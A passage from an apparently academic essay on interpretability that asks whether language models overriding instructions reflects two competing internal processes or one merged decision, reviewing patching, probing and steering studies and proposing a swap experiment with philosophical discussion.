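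They also measured habit strength by how often a country appeared in the training text. The model gave the memorised capital more often for countries that appeared more often. This effect disappeared after they reversed the head, as expected if the head promotes memorised answers. If the head did only that, the effect of how common the wrong city was should have remained, but it disappeared too. Memorised answers had fallen to 4%, which left little room for either effect to show, so the comparison is inconclusive.

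*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Two attention heads in its last two layers made up about 70% of the heads' total contribution against the false answer. Multiplying their attention to the false word by 5 raised the share of factual answers from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%.

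This also counts against a merged decision at those heads. GPT-2 nearly always copied the false word, so amplifying a site that held the winning answer should have produced more copying. These heads oppose the answer that usually wins, which is good evidence that the network contains opposing influences but much weaker evidence about what those influences are. The heads attend to "Google" and lower its logit without raising the logit of "Apple". Ortu and colleagues noticed this but still described the result as a stronger factual mechanism.

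### Heads that suppress true answers too

In Ortu and colleagues' prompts, the word available for copying is always false, so a head that suppresses falsehoods and a head that suppresses anything copied would behave identically. Campregher, Chen and colleagues separated the two in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) by putting the true answer in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, amplifying them should have done no harm, but the share of factual answers fell steadily. In GPT-2 it dropped below 90% when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by 5 and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

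The label "factual mechanism" therefore seems to be wrong for these heads. A variable for promoting the fact and a variable for suppressing copying make the same predictions on the original prompts. When the copied word is true, only the second predicts that amplifying the heads will reduce correct answers. A two-process model might still fit GPT-2, but its variables would be copying and the suppression of copying, and GPT-2 would output "Apple" mainly because it had suppressed "Google".

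Even the factual answers may come partly from copying. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the right answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With the heads amplified tenfold, GPT-2 gave the factual answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, where it gave neither candidate answer 45% of the time. Pythia-6.9B depended less on this overlap, and on prompts without it the intervention raised factual answers from about 30% to about 40%.

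Campregher and colleagues also found that a head's role can depend on the subject matter. One Pythia head promotes the copied answer when the question is about a location and the remembered one when it is about a language. Its average effect is close to zero, so it would probably look irrelevant in a study that averaged over all prompts.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) extended the work to Llama 3.1 8B in a second replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found one head that strongly favoured copying, while support for the factual answer was spread over several heads. Turning off the copying head, or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the fact, increased factual answers only from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether the larger model spreads this work over more components or the method failed to find the important ones.

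Rewording the prompt had as large an effect as amplifying the two heads. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", raised GPT-2's share of factual answers from 5.0% to 49.8% with no change to the network. Amplifying the heads on the original prompts raised it to 46.2%. Changing the opening word had a smaller effect, and not always in the expected direction. Starting the prompt with "Fact Check" instead of "Redefine" lowered the share to 3.4%, so GPT-2 seems to be completing a repeated sentence rather than following a request to redefine something. This is one reason not to treat these results as evidence about instructions.

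The two replications share an author and most of their prompts, so they are not fully independent. Dotsinski and colleagues also regard the suppression of the false word as support for the original account, since they did not test true statements.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) comes closer to testing instructions, because its prompts include an instruction to answer either from the context or from prior knowledge. It uses patching to learn a one-dimensional subspace for this choice, then changes the model's behaviour by setting the value there. Under a one-process model, we would expect a single dimension to decide between the two sources. But when the model obeys, the source it uses always matches the instruction, so the dimension could carry only the instruction's influence. Distinguishing these explanations would require prompts on which the model answers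 from the other source despite the instruction.

### Instructions that oppose a habit

Behavioural studies show that such prompts exist. On Stroop trials where the word and colour clash, the models in *CogBattery* answered with the word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for humans. These answers made up most of the models' errors, so the models usually erred by giving the habitual answer rather than by failing at random.

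Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked Qwen3.5 models to choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to give twice the answer to a sum. They counted failures only on items the model had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction. The failure rates on RACE-M, a set of four-option reading-comprehension questions, were as follows.

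| Model size | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept giving the correct option | 95.72% | 97.97% | 80.74% | 25.09% | 4.15% |

Choosing options at random would fail 25% of the time, so the three smallest models are clearly reverting to habit. The 9B model's average could reflect either partial obedience or guessing. Larger models don't always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the failure rate rose from 5.19% at 9B to 17.73% at 27B.

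These are real overrides, but the study did not intervene inside the models. Its results rule out only the hypothesis that the instruction always determines the output. A single process that became better at using the instruction as models grew would produce the same failure rates as two competing processes whose relative strength changed.

Wang's study of redefined words, in which "doctor" might mean "forest", also measures the strength of each word's ordinary association. It separately prompts the model, with no redefinition, for a word related to "doctor" and records the model's preference for "hospital" over "forest". Interference is the drop in the margin for "forest" compared with a neutral word. Across 7,744 observations from 11 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each extra natural-log unit of ordinary preference was associated with 0.086 more interference, or 0.114 more after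 controlling for word frequency, model size and other factors.

The relationship also depended on the type of redefinition:

| Redefinition | Example | Average interference | Slope with habit strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | apple means river | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Another sense or entity | jaguar means car | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical term | thread means process | 2.54 | 0.185 |
| Antonym | small means big | 1.16 | 0.026, not distinguishable from zero |

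A stronger habit weakens the right answer more, except with antonyms. A two-process model broadly predicts this, but the slopes are too shallow for its simplest version. If the network subtracted the full ordinary preference from the pull of the definition, each unit of preference would reduce the margin by one unit. The actual reduction is between a twelfth and a fifth of a unit. Either the definition weakens most of the habit before the two combine, or the ordinary preference is a poor measure of the habit's pull in these prompts. A single process that takes both the definition and the word's usual meaning into account could also produce a shallow slope.

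Wang's interventions can't settle this, because they used only antonyms, the one type for which habit strength made no clear difference. Copying at the three positions described earlier (the redefined word, its new meaning and the word's later use in the question) restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin. This shows that the positions matter, but copying would work just as well if they held a single merged decision, because the patched prompt ends up with the source's answer and roughly the source's margin. In an early layer, copying at the two positions where the prompts differ is also close to replacing the input.

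Wang's more specific donor test replaced only the activation for the new meaning with one from another item, which reduced recovery in all 142 cases. But other items usually have a different right answer, so the swap may have brought in the wrong word instead of weakening the link between "doctor" and "forest". Wang suggests using donors with the same right answer to separate these possibilities. A test of the two-process model would also need to vary habit strength while keeping the definition fixed, and compare the margins with each rival model's predictions.

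### Evidence against evidence, instruction against instruction

Some experiments put both sides of the conflict in the prompt, so neither is a trained response. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models several worked examples of an unnamed arithmetic operation and corrupted one of them. Across four models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two tasks, the corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as many as 58. When it made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted example's rule 81% of the time.

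Jiao and colleagues trained probes to detect each rule from the network's activations. Both the correct rule and the corrupted one were readable in the early and middle layers, while a preference for either answer appeared only in the late layers. Detecting both rules is more informative than detecting only the winning one, since a site that held only a merged decision would not encode the losing rule. But the corrupted example is in the prompt, and a network may retain information about its prompt without using it. Masking a few heads that were sensitive to the corruption improved performance by more than 10%, so those heads affect the network's answers. This doesn't show that they use the two rules the probes found. Testing that would require swapping in a different strength for one rule while holding the other fixed.

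In many applications a model receives a system message from the developer and a separate message from the user. The developer's instructions are supposed to take priority. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct prompts in which the two messages conflicted, for example over the number of sentences in the reply. For comparison, other prompts put both demands in the user's message and attributed them to people of different status, or to a majority and a minority. From the activations just before the reply, probes predicted which instruction the model would follow, or whether it would follow neither. Their AUC was above 0.89 in every setting. (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.)

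Zeng then added up the attention heads' contributions from each instruction to the logit of the first word in the reply. In 25.61% of the system-user prompts, one instruction raised that logit and the other lowered it. This method is less arbitrary than splitting a margin, because the words of the prompt determine which contributions belong together. But the first word is often weak evidence about the conflict, since a reply of ten sentences and a reply of three may begin with the same word. The sum also omits effects that reach the output through later layers, and a head's contribution from one instruction can depend on the content of the other.

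Zeng's steering experiment shows how an intervention can appear to strengthen an instruction. The steering vector was the average activation for prompts that cited a majority view minus the average for system-user prompts. Zeng hoped that adding it would make the model obey the system message. When the system message specified fewer than 5 words and the user message more than 30, strong steering shortened the reply. When Zeng swapped the two requirements, steering still shortened the reply, although the system message now specified more than 30 words. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of who gives the instruction. It could also simply favour short replies. Before the swap, even a random vector of the same magnitude shortened the reply substantially.

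### Reading the winner and changing it

*How Language Models Choose Sides*, by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), is the largest study of this conflict. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as replying in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain English, and tested eight models. Every model met more than 90% of the demands when there was no conflict. When the demands conflicted, models obeyed the system message between 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 96% of the time. Llama followed a demand 29 percentage points less often when it was in the system message than in a control where both demands were in the user's message, so its preference for the user isn't just a preference for the later demand.

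Llama rarely obeyed the system message, but a probe could predict from its activations which message it would obey. The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the two outcomes, was 0.97. A classifier given only the pair of demands, their phrasing and which message contained which demand reached 0.80. That classifier adds up the separate effects of these features, so it can't represent patterns that depend on a combination of them, such as a preference for plain English over JSON whichever message asks for it. A probe can pick up such patterns from the activations, so part of the 17-point gap may reflect information about the prompt rather than a decision about which message to obey.

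A probe that perfectly identifies the winning instruction would fit either a one-process or a two-process model. A one-process model has a single variable for the favoured answer, which the probe could read, and a two-process model also makes the winner readable because the winner is whichever pull is larger. As Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out, every deterministic network that sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other must carry information that distinguishes the two cases. A probe for the strength of the losing instruction, tested on prompts with the same winner, would be more relevant.

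There may not be one general variable for the winner. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of demand averaged 0.68 on that category but 0.50, which is chance, on the others.

Steering adds evidence that the network uses the information. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on each of four conflicts, averaged the four probe directions and added the result at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. Obedience to the system message rose from 0.132 to 0.530, not counting broken replies such as repetition loops. With the direction that best separated the outcomes, obedience reached only 0.156, so a direction that is excellent for predicting which instruction wins can be almost useless for changing the outcome.

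The averaged direction increases obedience to the system instruction, which shows that the site is relevant. But this result doesn't distinguish a one-process model from a two-process model. A one-process model predicts the increase if the direction carries the merged decision, and a two-process model predicts it if the direction strengthens the system instruction or weakens the user's.

A further doubt is that, in two of the conflicts, the direction may be favouring a particular kind of reply instead of strengthening the system instruction. If it strengthened the instruction, it should work whichever demand the system message contains. It did so for the choice between bullets and numbered lists, and for the choice of opening word. But it produced 85% obedience when the system message asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, and almost none when the system message asked for JSON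 and the user asked for plain English. Past and present tense showed the same asymmetry. Some of the apparent successes with tense were also scoring errors, because the automatic check looked for past-tense verbs and counted replies in the future tense as present.

### No direct comparison yet

None of these studies reports an IIA for a two-process model, and none compares such a model with a one-process model on swaps where the two predict different outputs. No other published study appears to have done either for instruction override in a language model.

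The nearest attempt concerns world action models, which turn instructions into actions rather than text. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) proposes that these models fail to follow an instruction when a learned preference for one object outweighs the instruction to act on another. It tests this by moving the component associated with the preference onto the instructed object and, separately, by strengthening the signal from the instruction. It treats success with both interventions as strong evidence for competition.

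The question requires separate interventions on the model's habitual preference and on the instruction. However, both interventions push the model towards the instructed object, so a single variable for the favoured object could respond to either. The study could isolate the instruction by changing only that part of the prompt, but it couldn't isolate the preference from the object it was attached to, so moving the preference may also have moved other information about the object.

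The language-model studies have a further limit, which is size:

| Study | Models observed | Models altered internally |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 70M–2.8B | up to 2.8B |
| Ortu and colleagues | up to 6.9B | 117M and 6.9B |
| Campregher and colleagues | 117M and 6.9B | 117M and 6.9B |
| Dotsinski and colleagues | 117M–8B | 117M–8B |
| Wang | 1B–9B | 1B–2B |
| Jiao and colleagues | 0.6B–8B | up to 8B |
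| Zeng | 8B | 8B |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | about 2B–70B | 8B |
| Farajidizaji and Raina | 0.8B–27B | none |
| *CogBattery* | 0.36B–141B | none |

No study in this table altered the internals of a model larger than 8 billion parameters. In Farajidizaji and Raina's tests, the 27B model reverted to habit much less often than the 0.8B model on every dataset, so a mechanism found in a small model may not explain the overrides that remain in a large one.

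### The missing experiment

The experiment needs separate swaps of habit strength and instruction strength. Some of the published tasks are unsuitable for this. To report the opposite of a text's sentiment, a model presumably has to work out the true sentiment first, so weakening the habitual answer could weaken the instructed one too. Doubling the answer to a sum has the same problem. In the French case, the instruction names its answer directly, and the English habit can vary independently of it. It could go as follows:

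1. Measure the strength of the habit on prompts with no language instruction, as Wang did for familiar words, by recording how much the model prefers an English first token to a French one. Measure the strength of several instruction wordings on a separate set of requests. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' grid of five system wordings and five user wordings is a useful precedent.

2. Use these measurements to assign prompts to the four $(D, I)$ types before looking at the replies. Report how many prompts don't get the reply that their type predicts.

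3. Search for a $D$ site and an $I$ site in the same layer, using the controls described earlier. Leave the two most informative kinds of swap out of the search, so that it can't train the alignment to pass them.

4. Search equally hard for a site that fits the one-process model.

5. Copy one site at a time between every pair of prompt types, and record the logits as well as the language of the reply.

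With two sites, eight swaps distinguish the two-process model from a merged decision:

| Site copied | Source $(D, I)$ | Base $(D, I)$ | Two-process | Merged decision | Irrelevant site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | (2, 3) | (0, 1) | English | French | French |
| $D$ | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | English | French | English |
| $D$ | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | French | English | French |
| $D$ | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | French | English | French |
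| $I$ | (0, 1) | (2, 3) | English | French | French |
| $I$ | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | English | French | English |
| $I$ | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | French | English | French |
| $I$ | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | French | English | French |

A merged decision would score zero on these eight, but a site that did nothing would score 75%. Only two swaps rule out both explanations: $(2, 3)$ into $(0, 1)$ at the $D$ site and $(0, 1)$ into $(2, 3)$ at the $I$ site. Those are the two to leave out of the search and report separately.

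Copying both sites at once allows an even stricter test. The analyst takes $D$ from a $(2, 3)$ prompt and $I$ from a $(0, 1)$ prompt, and puts both into a $(0, 3)$ prompt. All three prompts get French replies on their own, but the two-process model predicts an English reply after the swap. As with single swaps, the margin should also match that of ordinary $(2, 1)$ prompts.

Campregher and colleagues' result suggests adding prompts that say "Respond in English". The prompts so far always ask for French, so they can't distinguish a $D$ site that favours English from one that suppresses whatever language the instruction names. Copying a high value of $D$ into one of these new prompts should make English more likely if the site favours English, and less likely if it suppresses the instructed language.

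This would take little compute in a small model. The main test needs 23,616 swaps (738 for each pair of prompt types at each site), and each produces only one token. Campregher and colleagues used about 24 hours of GPU time for their entire study, which included a model with 6.9 billion parameters. A larger model would need more compute, but Llama 3 70B Instruct is a good candidate because its weights are public and it failed to reply in French on nearly half of Marchisio and colleagues' prompts.

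## When the division into two processes belongs to the analyst

Suppose this experiment gives a middling result at the $D$ site. The two-process model correctly predicts the reply for 80% of swaps in each of the eight kinds where the candidate models disagree, and for all swaps of the other kinds. It therefore scores 90%, or 0.6 after correcting for a floor of 75%. The merged-decision model, its one-process rival, scores 75%. On the four kinds of swap where these two models predict different replies, the two-process model is right 80% of the time and the merged-decision model 20%.

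A sceptic could accept these numbers and still say that the analyst imposed the division into habit and instruction. This objection might mean the network contains no such separation, so the two-process model is false. It might mean the evidence fits several divisions equally well, so nobody has a reason to prefer this one. Or it might mean the analyst knows the network is more complicated but describes it with two processes because that is close enough for some purpose.

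Each charge needs different evidence. A score close to the floor after a thorough search suggests that the separation isn't there, although a search limited to rotations could miss a pull that the network stores in another form. A tie between rival models suggests that the evidence doesn't favor either one, even if both score high. For example, the two-process and merged-decision models can both score 100% on prompts with a single instruction. A use-based cutoff supports only the charge of simplification, because it reflects how much error someone will tolerate.

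The example fits none of these descriptions neatly. The score is well above the floor, the two-process model clearly outperforms the rival model, and nobody has said what the two-process model is for. Whether the override counts as a conflict therefore depends on what it takes for a network to have the structure a model describes.

### Five views of the same score

On a strict realist view, a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm abstracts it exactly. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, discuss a network that nearly matches a simple circuit for comparing objects but treats one pair of different objects as the same. A second circuit with this exception built in matches the network perfectly, so strictly speaking, they say, the network implements the second circuit and not the first. The argument for this strictness is that an algorithm specifies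 what would happen under every intervention, so a network that departs from it even once is computing something else. The strict view also avoids having to set a cutoff for how closely the network and the algorithm must match.

By this standard, the network in the example implements neither the two-process model nor its rival. But the model that matches it exactly might still have two separate pulls. For example, $D$ might be high for English requests and also for French requests full of English names. Failing the exact test therefore doesn't show that the separation is missing. The strict standard also rejects a model at 0.99 just as it does at 0.6, so it helps little in weighing partial evidence.

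The choice of model also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a French request full of English names, with a single instruction, gets an English reply because the $D$ site has a high value. Under the two-process model, the site has misrepresented the language of the request, but under the exact model, $D$ means "in English or full of English names", so the value is correct. Geiger and colleagues point out that calling something a misrepresentation seems to require preferring a model that may be less accurate. They suggest that one reason to prefer it might be that a larger system treats the exceptions as errors and corrects them, and another might be that the simpler model predicts new cases better.

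On a graded view, implementation comes in degrees. A pocket calculator that fails on numbers with more than ten digits still adds. On this view, the network partly implements the two-process model, and implements it better than the one-process model. But 0.6 isn't a complete measure of the degree, since a graded verdict must also include which prompts the two-process model works on.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. His example is a picture of 900 dots, printed as alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. With a quarter of the dots changed, an efficient code needs about 730 bits, plus a few to describe the stripes, so the stripes are a real pattern even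 though about 225 dots don't match them.

The same calculation works for the replies after 1,000 swaps, spread evenly over the 16 pairs of prompt types. The table gives the number of bits needed to record whether each reply was in English or French, using each model's predictions and how often each prediction is right. It excludes the bits needed to describe the model itself.

| Description of the replies | Bits |
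|---|---|
| every reply listed separately | 1,000 |
| only the fact that a quarter are in English | 811 |
| the merged-decision model | 738 |
| the two-process model | 446 |

Both models pass Dennett's test if their descriptions are short enough, because the test compares a description with the bit map and not with rival descriptions. In Dennett's story, Jones bets on a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and allows for only 5% error. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, and Jones answers that he is getting just as rich with less work. For Dennett, both patterns can be real. A stricter rule would require a pattern to predict using fewer bits than its rivals. The two-process model meets that rule here if its second variable takes fewer than 292 bits to describe. That depends on whether the description has to include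 the direction in the network.

Dennett also describes a case in which the choice is up to the observer. Two interpretations of a person both predict well over the long run but disagree on crucial occasions. Sometimes one predicts correctly and sometimes the other, and nothing about the occasions helps either interpreter improve. He argues that no deeper fact then settles which interpretation is right. This would be a permanent version of the undecided case. The example differs because the two-process model predicts correctly in four out of five disagreements. It would be much closer to Dennett's case if each model were correct in half of them and no feature of the prompts predicted which.

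A real pattern may reveal little about the mechanism behind it. Dennett produces similar stripes in two ways. One program prints clean stripes and adds noise. The other starts with blurry clusters of dots and repeatedly sharpens the contrast, so there were never any clean stripes. He argues that it can be rational to give both pictures the same short description even when we can tell them apart. But the difference in how they were made is what matters for a claim about processes inside a network. Swaps help because they show what happens when one part changes, but they cover only the sites and values that the analyst chose.

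On a pragmatic view, every such model is an idealisation, and we should judge it by how well it serves a purpose. Engineers use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that a good explanation suits the goals of the people who use it, and they treat prediction in new circumstances as central. If a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation, we might credit her with a general method for comparing relations. She should then also manage the task with up and down arrows. If she can't, she represented at best sameness in some narrow domain.

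In the example, a pragmatist might use the two-process model to estimate how much a repeated instruction will help on average, but not to predict individual replies. A model that scores 0.6 for both French and German may be more useful than one that scores 0.9 for French and 0 for German. That usefulness is a good reason to keep an imperfect model, but it isn't evidence that the network keeps the two pulls separate.

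The deflationary view holds that talk of processes adds nothing to the next-token distribution, because the weights and the prompt already determine the probability of every token. This is a fair objection to anyone whose only evidence for a contest is an English reply. But the distribution on ordinary prompts doesn't include the results of swaps, which distinguish the models in the example.

A deflationist could reply by adding to the list the distribution after every possible intervention. The list would then contain every fact that the two-process model is meant to summarise. However, such a list is a bit map in Dennett's sense. The two-process model is useful because it is far shorter and still predicts most of the results, including those of swaps that nobody has run.

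The graded view seems best suited to the example, if it includes a comparison with rival models. It allows for a network that separates the two influences imperfectly, which the strict and deflationary views do not. The pattern-based view also gives a reason to ask how much complexity the second variable adds, and the pragmatic view gives a reason to test the model on new prompts.

### The same dispute in psychology

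Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have two kinds of mental process, one automatic and one deliberate. Keren and Schul (2009) questioned whether such theories are coherent and well supported by evidence. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, criticise the usual typology, in which one type of process is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and the other is the opposite in every respect. They argue that this division is untested and untenable. Skilled typing, for instance, seems to be both intentional and efficient.

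In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) reply that a dual-process theory doesn't need this list of features and could rest on a single dichotomy. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) had already complained that critics treat many different theories as one. In the version they prefer, fast autonomous processes supply a default response, which stands unless reasoning intervenes.

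The two-process model of instruction override also makes only one distinction, between a pull that depends on the language of the request and a pull that depends on the instruction, so Melnikoff and Bargh's objection doesn't count against the model. It would count against an analyst who found a $D$ site and then called it fast, automatic or effortless, because the swaps don't test for any of those features.

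A second dispute is over how to infer the number of processes from behaviour. Researchers often rely on dissociations, in which a change affects one measure but not another. Newell and Dunn (2008), in *Dimensions in data*, argue that this reasoning is flawed. Suppose repeating the instruction raises the share of French replies to long requests from 60% to 90%, but leaves the share for short questions at 100%. The share for short questions had no room to rise, so the difference doesn't show that they involve a different process. The chapter *Functional Dissociation* concludes that a dissociation is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for more than one underlying variable.

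Newell and Dunn recommend state-trace analysis, which involves plotting one measure against another and examining the shape of the result. The table shows two possible outcomes of an invented experiment. Both outcomes have the same share of French replies to short questions and differ only for long requests.

| Request | Instruction given | Short questions | Long requests, outcome A | Long requests, outcome B |
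|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | once | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| half French | once | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| English | twice | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| half French | twice | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| English | three times | 80% | 60% | 60% |

In outcome A, the two measures always rise together, so all five points lie on one rising line. A single quantity, such as how strongly the network favours French, could produce them. In outcome B, the points for English requests lie on one line and those for half-French requests on another. The share for short questions always rises down the table, while the share for long requests rises and falls. Henson identified this pattern as evidence against a single module, provided that more of the underlying quantity always raises both measures.

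Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, note that a quantity might first raise a measure and then lower it. The results would lie on one bent curve, and five points are too few to distinguish a bent curve from two separate lines. Testing more conditions could settle that. A more serious limit, they argue, is that the plot shows how many parameters vary, not how many systems there are. They illustrate the possible plots with a single model of how people sort objects into categories. Varying one or both of two parameters produces a steadily rising curve, a bent curve, two separate curves and a scatter of points.

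Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, demonstrate the problem with a small recurrent network, which feeds its earlier internal state back into itself. They trained copies of it on sequences that followed one of two rules, and changed only the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change after each error. Plotting performance on one rule against performance on the other gave separate curves for learning rates of 0.15 and 0.4. Adding the learning rate to a regression that predicted performance on one rule from performance on the other raised the variance explained from 94.6% to 98.1%. One adjustable process can therefore produce two curves, since every copy had the same design, which most psychologists would regard as a single system.

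The method can still expose claims for which even the number of underlying variables is doubtful. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2018) conclude that much of the support for dual processes in reasoning disappears under realistic assumptions, as does most of the evidence for two systems of category learning.

Ren and Wang (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models in *Automatic or Controlled?*. They had 15 models classify words as living or nonliving, and repeated each word after one or more other words. In every base model (one without instruction tuning), repetition helped about as much after 15 intervening words as after one. In most instruction-tuned models, the benefit faded with distance, and in the largest of them repetition eventually did harm. Ren and Wang describe this as a qualitative split between automatic and controlled processing.

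However, the split is between different networks, so it doesn't show that any one network contains both processes. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the benefit in tuned models declined steadily as size increased from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. That could reflect a single quantity that changes with tuning and size, such as how much a model discounts repetition. Ren and Wang also disabled attention heads that retrieve earlier occurrences of a word, which sharply reduced the benefit only in base models. This is stronger evidence of a difference in mechanism, but the same result would be expected if tuned models used the same heads and relied on them less.

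An analyst who can run swaps could still find state-trace plots of the logits useful as a preliminary check. If only one quantity appears to vary, the prompts probably haven't tested the two-process model fairly.

### Two processes from one objective

Language models learn mainly by minimising one prediction error, and it's tempting to infer that they must therefore contain one process. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, show why the inference fails. They train an agent to maximise

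$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\big[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\big]$$

$R$ is reward, and $\pi$ is the control policy, which chooses the agent's actions. The default policy $\pi_0$ is a simpler guide to the same behaviour. $L(\pi_0)$ measures its complexity in bits, and $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ measures how far the control policy departs from it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much these two quantities matter relative to reward. The agent does best if the default policy captures common behaviour in few bits and the control policy departs from it only when the reward justifies it.

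Two recurrent networks of the same size and with the same inputs represent the policies. On a Stroop task, the default network learned to respond only to the word, as a reading habit would, and ignored both the colour and the instruction to name the colour or read the word. The control network used the instruction. The two policies differed most when the agent had to name a colour that clashed with the word. In a navigation task with two goals, disabling the control network made the agent head for the more frequent goal even when the cue indicated the other one.

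Moskovitz and colleagues decided in advance to use two networks and to penalize only one for its complexity. Training then determined what each network did, including which parts of the input the default network ignored. The resulting division of labour wasn't always clean. In a task meant to distinguish habitual from goal-directed learning, most of the settings they explored produced a mixture of the two.

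The results show that one objective can produce two distinguishable processes in an agent built with two networks, but they don't establish that a language model has two processes. Ordinary language-model training neither adds a second network nor penalizes one part of the model for its complexity.

### Choosing a question and determining its answer

An analyst of a language model chooses the variables, the prompts, the kind of map and the metric. Another analyst might choose differently and get a different score, so the result is relative to those choices, though not subjective.

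Dennett gives the example of the centre of population of the United States, which he defines as the point with equal numbers of inhabitants to the north and south, and equal numbers to the east and west. He has to decide who counts as an inhabitant and which part of the body marks a person's position (he picks the navel). Someone else could define the centre differently. But once he has settled the definition, the location depends on where people are, and he can be wrong about it.

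An analyst who swaps a rotated direction in layer 14 on requests about medicine chooses what to test, but the network determines whether the reply changes to English. Another analyst who tests layer 25 and finds only a merged decision hasn't contradicted the first, because they tested different layers.

The analyst's choices start to determine the answer when they depend on the results. This happens when the analyst drops the prompts on which the model failed, or searches through maps so flexible that some map would have produced any desired result. A practical test is whether the procedure could have favoured the one-process model if the network had been different, because if it couldn't, the score reflects the procedure.

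A question can be pointless even if it has an objective answer. Dennett's "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is as precisely defined as a centre of gravity but, unlike a centre of gravity, is useless to science. Two variables that score reliably on one set of prompts might also be precisely defined but useless. They become more interesting if they predict results on new topics and in new languages, because the analyst didn't choose them to fit those results.

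### Findings that favour "found" or "imposed"

The strongest evidence that a division was found would be that the two-process model succeeds at both sites on swaps the search never used, especially swaps where the merged-decision and irrelevant-site models both predict the wrong reply. This evidence should count for more if the same two variables also work when the prompts ask for German, and if the two-process model still does better than the other models after moderate changes to the prompts or the metric.

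Several findings should make someone more inclined to think that the analyst imposed the division, though not all in the same sense. If the two-process model scores just as well on a network with random weights, there is no reason left to believe in the separation. If a rival model ties with it after an equally hard search, the division remains undecided. If the two-process model fits only on prompts with the same instruction strength, the division may be false at that site.

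Trying to repair the model can also show whether the original division was roughly right. Suppose most of the failures in the example involve requests full of English names, and counting those requests as English raises the corrected score from 0.6 to 0.9 on new prompts. The repaired model still has a pull from habit and a pull from the instruction, so the original division was roughly right. In other cases, the repair replaces the variables. When Campregher and colleagues put true statements in the prompt, a contest between remembering and copying in GPT-2 looked more like one between copying and the suppression of copying. There were still opposing influences, but the original division between them came from the analysts.

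Before any repair, the example supports "found" for the claim that this site needs more than one variable, because when the two models disagree, the merged-decision model is wrong four times out of five. The example gives weaker support to the claim that the two variables are habit and instruction, because the unexplained fifth could be noise or the analyst may have divided the processes in the wrong place.

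Two separable causes don't necessarily conflict. The agent built by Moskovitz and colleagues has two separate networks that often prefer different actions, but it always acts on the control policy, and they say the systems don't compete directly. Because the control policy overwrites the default one, swapping in the default network's output from another trial would presumably leave the action unchanged, and the test would classify that network as an irrelevant site. The default policy, or habit, had its influence during training, when the objective penalised the control policy for departing from it.

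The two policies disagree, but they don't compete to determine the action at the moment of choice. A language model could work the same way, with one part registering the habitual answer while another alone determines the reply. To call an override a conflict, the analyst therefore has to show that both processes affect the same choice on the same prompt. If setting $D$ to 0 in a $(2, 3)$ prompt doesn't make French more probable, the analyst may have found two processes but has no evidence that they conflicted on that prompt.
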